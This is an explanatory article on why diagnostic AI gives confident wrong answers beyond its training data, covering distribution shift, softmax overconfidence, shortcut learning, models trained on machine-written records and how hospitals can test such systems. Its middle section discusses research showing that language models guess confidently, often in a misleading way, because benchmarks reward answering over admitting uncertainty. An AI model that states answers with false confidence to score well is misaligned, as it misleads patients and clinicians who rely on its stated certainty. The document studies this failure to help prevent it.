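# Diagnostic AI beyond its training data: confident errors, unreliable web sources and the checks against them

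## How a diagnostic system runs out of data

Diagnostic AI is software that uses information about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a written description of symptoms, to suggest a diagnosis or estimate how likely a disease is. It relies on patterns in a limited set of earlier cases and texts, and it runs out of data when that set contains little or nothing relevant to the patient. It usually answers anyway, often just as confidently, and if it can search the web, it may rely on poor sources. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, treats this as a matter of reliability, which it defines as the ability to do the intended job accurately, consistently and robustly, especially when conditions differ from those in training.

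### Three kinds of system

A classifier gives every image it receives a label from a fixed list, whatever the image shows. Developers train it on thousands of images that doctors have already labelled, and it learns which visual patterns go with which label. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) includes two typical examples. One classifier, trained on 35,126 retinal photographs, grades diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the eye, on a five-step scale. The other, trained on 129,732 chest X-rays, sorts them into "no finding" and "disease".

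Risk models learn from health records which combinations of vital signs, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses preceded a bad outcome in past patients. They then compute the probability of that outcome for a current patient from the patient's own record. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals have used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data these models use is a by-product of care, so a blood value exists only if somebody ordered the test.

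A large language model (LLM) learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and it answers by generating text. Some versions also accept images. An LLM has no fixed list of diagnoses and can name any disease described in its training texts. But the cases in those texts are not representative of the patients doctors see, because doctors publish case reports about unusual cases and hardly ever about ordinary colds. An LLM may therefore reproduce the textbook description of a rare syndrome and still be a poor guide to how common the syndrome is or how it looks in its early, less clear-cut form.

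An LLM without retrieval answers only from its training. With retrieval, software fetches documents from a guideline library, a journal index or the open web when a question is asked, and gives them to the model to answer from. Yang and colleagues list retrieval as one way to adapt a model to a field that its training covered poorly. How much retrieval helps depends on the documents it fetches.

### Who uses them

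OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day bring healthcare questions to its chatbot, ChatGPT. Healthcare accounted for over 5% of the chatbot's messages worldwide, and one in four of its 800 million or more regular users sent a message about it each week. These are the company's own counts, and they include messages about comparing insurance plans and disputing bills as well as symptoms. The number of people who wanted a diagnosis must be smaller, but OpenAI does not report it. In the United States, seven in ten healthcare conversations took place outside clinic hours, when a patient cannot easily check the answer with a doctor. By July, the weekly number of people with health questions had passed 300 million, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper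 into consumer health*.

Independent polling shows the same growth. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Of those monthly users, 69% were confident that they could tell whether a chatbot's health information was true or false.

The best-known figure for doctors' use of AI, 81%, includes some who may not use it. It comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which had 1,692 respondents. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presents it as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices, but the survey labels it "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% who had brought at least one application into their work with the 9% who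 were unsure which tools their practice offered. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. A larger share, 39%, used it to summarise research and standards of care, which can shape a diagnosis without being counted as diagnostic use.

ECRI is an independent US patient-safety organisation. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, published in January 2026, ranked chatbots first among the year's ten hazards, ahead of sudden losses of hospital computer systems and falsified medical products. ECRI points out that general chatbots are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for healthcare, and that they tend to answer even when the answer is unreliable. In one of its trials, ECRI asked a chatbot whether a return electrode, the pad that carries current back out of the body during electrosurgery, could go over the patient's shoulder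 blade. The chatbot answered that it could, a placement that would have put the patient at risk of burns.

The ranking is a judgement by experts, who draw on incident investigations, reporting databases and device tests, and it does not measure how often chatbots err. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI tested only general chatbots, not those built for health, such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence. In March, ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) ranked the wider use of AI in diagnosis first on a separate list of the year's patient-safety concerns. Counts of actual harm are harder to find. In August ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to capture and investigate AI errors, and called for more data on them.

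### Where the training distribution ends

The training distribution is the range and frequency of patients, diseases, devices and texts that a system learned from. Training data can include every relevant disease but in the wrong proportions. A case unlike those the system learned from is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and a case similar to them is called in-distribution. The border between the two is blurred. A new software version on a familiar scanner produces images slightly outside the training distribution, while a newborn is far outside the distribution of a system trained on adults. The makers of a classifier can count their training images, but a doctor using a commercial LLM generally has no way to look up whether its training texts covered a given disease, or how well.

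Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now receives. Engineers call it drift when it develops over time. In the technical literature, X is the system's input (the image, the record, the description) and Y is the disease. P(Y) is how common the disease is, P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the disease given a particular input, which a diagnostic system tries to estimate.

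The plainest gap is a disease that the training data never contained. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) gives the example of children with Canavan disease, a rare inherited disorder of the brain's white matter. These children often have enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, but so do patients with other conditions. A model that learned what enlarged ventricles mean from those other patients will wrongly apply the same interpretation to the children. The article classes this as concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same appearance now goes with a different disease. If Canavan disease is also missing from a classifier's list of possible diagnoses, the classifier cannot give the correct one. An LLM is probably better off, since its training texts likely included some description of the disease.

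A disease can also be present in the data but rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports on RARE25, a challenge for software that detects early neoplasia (abnormal growth) in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the lower gullet has changed. If one training image in a thousand shows the disease, a model that calls every image healthy is right 99.9% of the time, so training for average accuracy does little to make it detect the disease. Developers can deliberately add extra images of the rare cases, which gives the model more to learn from but also teaches it that the disease is more common than it is.

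Much of the research on medical images concerns new hospitals, populations and scanners. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes the usual form of this change as covariate shift: P(X) changes, because the images look different or come from different people, while P(Y|X) stays the same. In theory this shift is mild, because the link between image and disease still holds and much of what the model learned stays useful. But the model may have learned some other link. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, recounts the work of Zech and colleagues, whose pneumonia detector had picked up non-clinical features specific to particular hospitals. It did well on held-out X-rays from its own sites and much less consistently elsewhere. Similarly, outside evaluators reported that in routine use the Epic Sepsis Model distinguished poorly between patients with and without sepsis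 and gave inaccurate probabilities.

Researchers disagree on how to classify a change of scanner. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* counts it as covariate shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) uses imaging equipment to illustrate a different type of shift, in which the disease is as common as before but looks different in images, so P(X|Y) changes. The classification matters in practice because under covariate shift the old diagnostic rule remains correct, and the model only has to apply it to unfamiliar-looking inputs. If the new scanner changes how the disease itself appears, the model may need to relearn the rule.

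A diagnostic system also lacks anything that appeared after its training cut-off, the date at which its data end. A chest X-ray classifier finished in 2019 had no COVID-19 images and no COVID-19 label. Guidelines also change after the cut-off. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that an updated guideline can attach a different label to the same patient features. If a new guideline lowers the threshold for high blood pressure, a patient whose reading was normal last year now has a diagnosis with the same reading. Retrieval is most clearly useful here, because the new guideline is a document the software can fetch.

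Finally, a familiar disease can become more or less common. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a model that was trained when a disease was rare and is then used during an outbreak. The disease looks the same as before, so P(X|Y) is stable, but P(Y) has changed, and P(Y|X) changes with it. This is called label shift, prior shift or prevalence shift. As an invented example, suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with an infection and 10% of those without it. In a normal month, 10 patients in 1,000 have the infection. Nine of them show the shadow, but so do 99 of the 990 others, so a patient with the shadow has an 8% chance of being infected (9 out of 108). During an outbreak, 200 in 1,000 are infected. Of these, 180 show the shadow, as do 80 of the uninfected, so the chance rises to 69%. A model that still uses the earlier frequency will keep reporting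 8%.

Like outbreaks, seasons and the way developers select training cases change the frequency of a disease, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* notes. The article lists three things that need to account for the change: the probabilities, the threshold at which a probability becomes a decision, and the measurement of performance. A hospital that uses a threshold set on data in which the disease was common can get mostly false alarms, even though the software recognises the disease as well as before.

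Real data shifts seldom occur one at a time. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* moved a chest X-ray classifier from one public dataset to another, and the scanners, the patients and the frequency of disease all changed together. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* warns that a remedy for one type of shift can fail when several occur together. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is therefore little help, by itself, in identifying which gap in the data caused it.

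### Familiar cases with facts missing

A 60-year-old man types only that he has chest pain. This is a very familiar kind of case, and a system trained on general medicine has plenty to draw on. But it lacks information about this man, such as when the pain began, whether it spreads to his arm and what his heart tracing shows. The system should ask for these details, and once he replies, it can use what it has learned. Questions cannot resolve an OOD case in the same way. A fuller description may reveal that the case is unfamiliar, which is worth knowing, but it cannot make up for the missing training data.

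Studies often mix the two, which is partly excusable with health records because an empty field can carry information. Suppose a hospital measures lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, only when a doctor suspects sepsis. A missing value then suggests that nobody suspected it. If the hospital begins to measure lactate in everyone, a missing value loses that meaning, even though the patients are the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this clinical presence shift, a change in when staff record information and what they record, while the patients and the relation between their condition and its outcome stay the same. A model trained on records made under the old habits may not fit the new ones.

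Kopanitsa likewise counts missing and late inputs as a form of drift. He followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation and found that changes in the availability and timing of data were more strongly and consistently associated with worsening performance than changes in the patient population were. The study was observational and covered only four systems, so the cause of the decline remains uncertain. Still, the findings are a good reason not to attribute every loss of accuracy to unusual patients, since the cause may be a data problem such as laboratory results arriving two hours late.

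With chatbots, the missing facts are mostly those the user did not think to type. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that GPT‑5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. A month later, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. Both changes address missing information about the patient, but neither adds a disease to what the model has learned, so connecting even twenty years of records might not help a patient whose condition is outside its training data.

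### The shortage of new training material

AI developers also use "running out of data" to mean that there is too little new human-written text, or too few new clinical records and images, for the next round of training. That shortage is a problem for the people who build models. The OOD problem concerns how a finished system handles one patient, and it would exist even if data were plentiful.

In medicine, data is scarce largely because it is hard to access. OpenAI complains that much medical data remains fragmented, inaccessible or locked inside institutions. It proposes opening and connecting publicly funded datasets under privacy protections, with incentives for companies that hold small but valuable collections, such as those on rare diseases. OpenAI would benefit from this policy, so its argument calls for some caution, but it is right that better access would ease part of the shortage.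 Pooling records from many hospitals could increase the number of examples of a disease from a dozen to several hundred. It would not help with a disease that first appears next year, and it would help with a new scanner only if someone had already used that scanner and shared the images.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

A confidence score is the estimated probability that a system's answer is right. The system may report the score itself, or software may compute it from the system's outputs. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, while a system that is right on only 60% of them is overconfident. A confident error is a wrong answer given with confidence above a stated threshold, such as 90%.

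A model that is well calibrated on one set of patients may be poorly calibrated on the next. In the outbreak example, a probability of 8% was accurate in the normal month but far too low in the outbreak, even though the model had not changed. In all four systems that Kopanitsa followed, calibration drifted after deployment, often before the systems became visibly worse at telling sick patients from well ones.

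Abstention means declining to give a diagnosis. If the system also passes the case to a named human, this is called deferral. The simplest rule for abstaining is to set a minimum confidence score and withhold every answer below it. This rule catches unfamiliar cases only if their scores drop, and very often the scores stay high.

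## Why the answer stays confident without data behind it

### Percentages from a fixed list

A classifier first gives every disease on its list a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. It then turns the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

Here f_k is the raw score of disease k, K is the number of diseases on the list, and e is about 2.718. Suppose three diseases get scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the percentages are about 94%, 5% and 2% (rounding accounts for the extra 1%). If the patient has a fourth disease, the classifier may still report 94% for the first one, because the formula divides the full 100% among the three on the list.

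The 94% is a sensible estimate for the first disease if the patient must have one of these three, but the screen does not show that assumption. Softmax also uses only the differences between the scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 produce the same percentages as 4, 1 and 0. A patient who fits all three diseases badly can therefore get the same 94% as a patient who fits the first one very well.

Some chest X-ray classifiers score each finding separately, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100 and can all be low at once. But healthy patients also get low percentages, so these scores alone can't distinguish a healthy patient from one with a condition the classifier wasn't trained to recognize.

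Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a very common type of neural network, the scores become more uneven as a case becomes stranger. These networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every raw score is a straight-line function of the input.

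Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing factor α eventually moves the input into one outer region, where it stays. Each score there equals α times a fixed slope, plus a constant, so the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing and the top percentage approaches 100%. In the example above, if the constants are negligible, doubling α turns the scores 4, 1 and 0 into 8, 2 and 0, which raises the top percentage from 94% to 99.7%. The proof holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two diseases have identical slopes in that region, a condition that trained networks can be expected to meet. Withholding answers below a minimum confidence does not catch these inputs, even if all the scores are first divided by a constant.

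It is less clear how much the theorem matters for medical images. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. An X-ray of an unseen lung disease is not very far from the training images, since the ribs and the heart are in their usual places. The fixed list probably explains the high score for such an X-ray better than the theorem does. The theorem seems more relevant to networks that work on laboratory values. A blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L is 99 mg/dL, for example, so a mix-up of units can multiply the input by 18.

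The effect depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with the older radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples and fade to zero far from all of them, so every disease gets nearly the same percentage. A 2023 follow-up, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, proves that adding a suitably designed extra class to a ReLU network also prevents arbitrarily high confidence in any disease, because the extra class outscores the diseases far from the data.

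### Shortcuts

In training, a classifier learns to use any image feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is related to the disease. Researchers call it shortcut learning when the classifier relies on a feature that predicts the disease only in the training hospitals. The pneumonia detector described earlier did this when it picked up features of particular hospitals.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers in a hurry often took their X-rays of infected patients from one collection and their X-rays of uninfected people from another, so any difference between the collections also predicted COVID-19 in the training data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained classifiers on such data and found that the classifiers relied on cues such as the position of the patient's shoulders and the letters that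 radiographers place on the film to mark left and right. The classifiers did very well on held-out images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere.

A shortcut explains the model's confidence as well as its error. In the training hospitals, the letter is correlated with the disease, so a high score is justified and the model can appear well calibrated. At a new hospital, the letter still produces a high score, even though it no longer carries any information about the patient.

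More recent work has found a related problem in vision–language models (LLMs that also accept images), which can use the wording of the question as a shortcut. Asked whether an X-ray shows a fracture, a model may give the answer that usually follows such a question and make little use of the X-ray. One way to detect this is to distort the image and check whether the output changes. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) combined signals of whether an answer rests on the image with the confidence scores of eight models. This raised AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average, and by 7.3 on open-ended questions. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. Part of the original confidence therefore apparently came from something other than the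 image. For yes/no questions, a simpler signal, the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", was more informative.

### Fluent text and the reward for guessing

LLMs are not usually limited to a fixed list of answers, so an LLM could write "I don't know." Instead, it often names a disease, and does so as fluently as when it has ample data. Fluency comes from patterns of grammar and style that recur in millions of texts, and a model can reproduce these perfectly while getting a fact wrong.

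*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains where such confident falsehoods come from and why they persist. *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version in April 2026.

The first step concerns pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word. The argument compares writing a correct statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is correct. If a model cannot do the easier task, it will also make errors when it writes. In symbols:

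err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In the formula, err is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is its error rate at sorting statements into valid and invalid when half of them are valid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. If the training texts never mention a person, the model can only guess whether a given birthday for that person is right, so err_iiv is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and the formula puts err close to 100%.

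This holds even if every training text is true. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A laboratory finding mentioned in only one case report is arguably this kind of fact. Most diagnostic knowledge is neither arbitrary nor rare. The signs of pneumonia, for example, follow from how lungs work and recur in thousands of texts. The result therefore applies more to the details of rare diseases than to everyday medicine.

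The second step concerns what happens after pretraining, when developers refine the model and compare versions on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

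*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer many and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

Developers often train models on human ratings, which can also encourage unwarranted confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 analysis, points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, the stage that uses these ratings.

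Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, an error should lose it 3 points, because at 75% the expected gain and loss cancel out. They tested this scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties, it improved every model's score. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than never answering.

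This is good evidence that the scoring rule determines which model looks better, but weaker evidence that scoring rules cause any particular model to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a 2026 study of invented references, notes that the analysis names both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as contributors but does not separate them empirically. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, another 2026 paper, explains that the argument is also stronger for multiple-choice tests than for open questions. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but a blind free-text diagnosis is almost never right, so guessing on open questions raises the score only if the model has some relevant information. A benchmark affects a model directly only if developers train on it. Otherwise it acts indirectly, through their choice of which version to release. OpenAI's own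 summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause the errors.

Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming shared industry benchmarks for much of the problem is convenient for a company that sells LLMs. The arithmetic is easy to check, though, and developers are still responsible for what they choose to optimise.

Researchers also disagree over whether better incentives could ever be enough. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, a 2026 paper on measuring perceived reliability, cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise said "I don't know". Both can be right, since such a system avoids errors by refusing most questions. For a diagnostic tool, the practical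 issue is how many useful answers it must withhold to avoid errors.

### Stated confidence and token probability

There is more than one way to get a confidence score from an LLM, and the scores may disagree. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software can derive a score from these probabilities. A user can also ask the model how sure it is and get an answer such as "90%".

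A token probability measures how likely a particular piece of text is to come next, not how likely the diagnosis is to be right. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" 40%, "myocardial infarction" 35% and everything else 25%. The first two are the same diagnosis, so the model gives it 75% in total, but the top answer shows only 40%. The probability can also be misleadingly high. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that text already points to one disease, so the probability of the disease's name may be close to 100% even if the reasoning was weak.

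The model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" the same way it generates the rest of the answer, and nothing forces the number to match the token probabilities. Byun and colleagues warn that a stated score may reflect both real uncertainty and how the model follows the instruction to give a number. They compared stated confidence with a third method, which asks the same question 20 times and counts how often each answer comes up, treating different wordings of one answer as the same. On closed questions, such as yes/no questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better than repetition did (an AUROC of 60% against 55%). For InternVL3-8B, repetition did better (66% against 52%). A hospital therefore cannot swap one type of score for another and keep the same threshold.

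A model's stated confidence can still be informative. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 artificial cases in which the patient had either probable Alzheimer-type decline or memory problems caused by depression, varied how clear the evidence was, and gave each case to a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, in three wordings. The model's average stated confidence was 85% when the evidence was strong and clear, and 64% when the evidence was balanced and some of it was missing. But when the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's and some of it conflicted, the model's average stated confidence was 73% and it was right in only four of nine trials (44%), which is too few to estimate the size of the gap precisely.

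### Rare diseases and the pull of common ones

In the same experiment, when the evidence favoured neither diagnosis, the model tended to choose depression rather than pick at random. The study cannot show why, but one possible reason for such a default is that some diagnoses appear far more often in the training data than others.

Training improves average accuracy, and a rare disease counts for little in that average. The system also sees too few examples of the disease to learn which features are typical of it and which just happened to belong to those few patients. A new patient with the disease then shares more learned features with some common condition, so the system diagnoses that condition instead.

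Doctors also favour common diseases, and rightly so. If a headache could be a migraine or a brain tumour, migraine is the better first guess. Doctors differ from the AI in how they respond to distinctive evidence. In an invented example, 10,000 patients have the same symptom, 100 because of a rare disease and 9,900 because of a common one. A certain skin sign occurs in 90% of the patients with the rare disease and 0.1% of the others. Before examining the skin, a doctor should put the chance of the rare disease at 1%. The sign appears in 90 patients with the rare disease and about 10 with the common one, so finding it raises the chance to about 90%.

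If a system's training data includes only two patients with the rare disease, and neither record mentions the sign, the system has no way to learn that the sign points to the disease. Its initial estimate of about 1% is correct, but keeping that estimate after the sign appears is a serious mistake. A reader can't tell from a single answer whether the system is giving sensible weight to the disease's rarity or has learned too little about the disease to recognize it. It is more informative to add the sign to the case and check whether the probability changes.

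Published case reports over-represent unusual patients, so an LLM trained on them may overestimate the likelihood of a famous rare syndrome and miss an obscure one that is no rarer.

### Training on machine-generated records

Developers already try to make up for missing data by adding artificial images to small collections. Hospital records also now contain text written by AI, which may end up in the next training set even if no one planned it. In the preprint *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models learn from such material repeatedly, analysing more than 800,000 synthetic data points, including clinical notes, X-ray reports and X-ray images.

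The first generation of each model learned from real records and then produced artificial ones. The next generation started again from the original, untuned model and learned only from those artificial records, and so on for four rounds. Because each generation started from the same untuned model, any decline comes from the data and not from repeated training of a single model.

In one experiment, the model wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. The X-rays stayed the same throughout, and only the reports it learned from were artificial. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. In a separate text-only experiment, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports by the fourth round, while pneumonia and other common findings remained.

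The models also became more confident in their own output. He et al. measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. After four rounds, a text model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones, so it would have seemed excellent to a developer who tested it only on text like its training text.

Some of the preprint's numbers are inconsistent. In one passage, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the share of X-rays reported as showing it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. Supposedly, 95.2% also received a normal report. The researchers counted findings by searching for keywords, and the search may have misread phrases such as "no pneumothorax". The direction of the overall result is believable, but the 40.3% is not reliable as a precise estimate.

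The set-up is also harsher than practice, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because hospitals do not throw away all human-written records after each round. In a text experiment, keeping 25% real reports in the mix lowered perplexity on real text from 211.5 to 8.19, and keeping 75% lowered it to 6.21. Increasing the number of artificial reports fivefold made it worse. Filtering out poor artificial reports helped somewhat, but with 25% real data the vocabulary still shrank to 93 words. The researchers did not try these remedies on the X-ray report writer, so it is unknown whether they would have reduced false reassurance.

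A smaller experiment is more relevant to developers who want to fill gaps in the training data on purpose. Adding 4,000 artificial X-rays to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve a classifier. But the image generator had no way to select which disease to draw, so the experiment did not test whether artificial images made specifically to show a rare disease would help.

The preprint calls for mandatory human verification but did not test whether it repairs the damage. Two doctors corrected 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were fit for use, and the amount of correction measured the summaries' quality. No model was then trained on the corrected versions. Checking records before they enter a training set could plausibly keep errors out of it, but the work grows quickly. The doctors changed 57% of the text in the first generation and 88% in the last two, by then writing most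 of each summary themselves.

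## Testing the system beyond the cases it learned from

Suppose a hospital's doctors ask an AI system 1,000 diagnostic questions a month. Most are about cases like those it learned from, and it usually answers these correctly, but it usually gets the remaining out-of-distribution (OOD) cases wrong.

| Cases | Questions | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 950 | 90% | 95 |
| OOD | 50 | 20% | 40 |
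| All | 1,000 | 86.5% | 135 |

OOD cases are 5% of the questions but 30% of the errors, yet the overall accuracy of 86.5% is close enough to 90% that it would probably alarm nobody. Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy on OOD cases falls. Suppose an update raises accuracy on in-distribution cases to 92% but halves it on OOD cases to 10%. Errors per 1,000 questions fall from 135 to 121 and overall accuracy rises to 87.9%, so a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would install the update.

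### A pooled score from two hospitals

The pneumonia detector that picked up features of particular hospitals shows how an average can mislead. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUROC for detecting pneumonia was 93.1% on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 81.5% on X-rays from Indiana, which supplied no training data.

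Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than any NIH X-ray would therefore give an AUROC of 86.1%. A neural network could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, using only the image. When Zech and colleagues scored the same detector on each hospital separately, it reached 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH. Much of the 93.1% had come from telling the hospitals apart, so the result in Indiana was probably closer to the detector's true ability.

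Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets with the same total number of pneumonia cases but different shares from each hospital. When one hospital supplied roughly ten times as many of the cases as the other, the model scored better on new X-rays from those two hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana.

The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the true AUROC could plausibly lie anywhere from 74.5% to 88.5%. A hospital can't tell in advance how much performance its system will lose on new data, and some systems lose little. *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection* describes one such system, which flags abnormal chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 83.1% when the developers trained and tested it on the same dataset, and 81.3% when they used different datasets for training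 and testing.

### Building the test groups

A tester first lists what the training data contain: the number of cases of each disease, the hospitals and years they came from, the patients' ages and the equipment used. The hospital then makes the same list for its own recent patients. The differences show where to test hardest. In the pneumonia data, for example, the average patient was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH, and the share of X-rays with pneumonia differed almost thirtyfold. With a commercial LLM, the hospital usually has no list of the training data and must find the weak areas through testing.

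Four groups of test cases cover the main gaps:

- **Rare diseases.** One month of records will contain few of them, so the hospital may have to search several years. Each case should come with a similar-looking case of a common disease, to show whether the system responds to the signs that tell them apart.
- **Unseen diseases.** A developer can create this group by leaving a disease out of training. A hospital can use diseases that are missing from the product's list. With a classifier, the tester counts how often it names a disease anyway, and how confidently.
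- **Recent cases.** These date from after the training cut-off and may include new diseases, treatments or guidelines.
- **Local cases.** These should be consecutive patients from the hospital's own wards and scanners, so that nobody can select the tidy ones.

The group of recent cases matters even for a disease the system has already learned from. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* retested a model on a larger, more recent set of X-rays, and its AUROC fell from 76% to 67%. The researchers considered several possible explanations, including immunisation, age and disease severity. Testers should label every case with its date, scanner and patient characteristics so that the cause of such a fall is easier to trace. A case can belong to several groups, for example when a rare disease is imaged on a new scanner.

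Each test case should contain every fact a doctor would need to reach the diagnosis. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from a gap in the training data or from facts missing from the case. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) included the necessary facts, and the chatbots still rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, with high confidence every time. A second version of each case, with some facts removed, can show whether the system asks for them.

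The tester should choose the groups and the acceptable error rates before the test, then report the number of cases and errors for each group. Otherwise it is tempting to merge a group with a bad result into a larger one.

The test is also invalid if the training data contains information about the test cases, a problem called leakage. With images, this often happens when some of a patient's X-rays go into the training set and others into the test set. Zech and colleagues avoided this with the Mount Sinai and NIH data by keeping all of each patient's X-rays in the same set.

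Leakage is harder to rule out with LLMs, whose training texts may include any published case along with its solution. Only the developer can search those texts for a test case. An outside tester can use cases written after the training cut-off, or unpublished local records that the hospital hasn't sent to a company that may train on them. The tester can also change the details of a published case without changing its diagnosis. If the system solves the original but fails the altered version, it probably memorized the answer.

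### How many cases each group needs

Ten rare-disease cases without an error are weak evidence that a diagnostic system is reliable. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n cases in a row right is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 26%, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.74^10, or about 5%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, ten cases without an error are therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%.

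The tester needs 59 cases without an error to claim an error rate under 5%, and 299 to claim a rate under 1%. If the system makes one error, the 5% claim requires 93 cases. The hypothetical hospital has only 50 out-of-distribution questions a month, spread over all kinds of unfamiliar patients, so collecting 59 cases of one kind could take a year or more.

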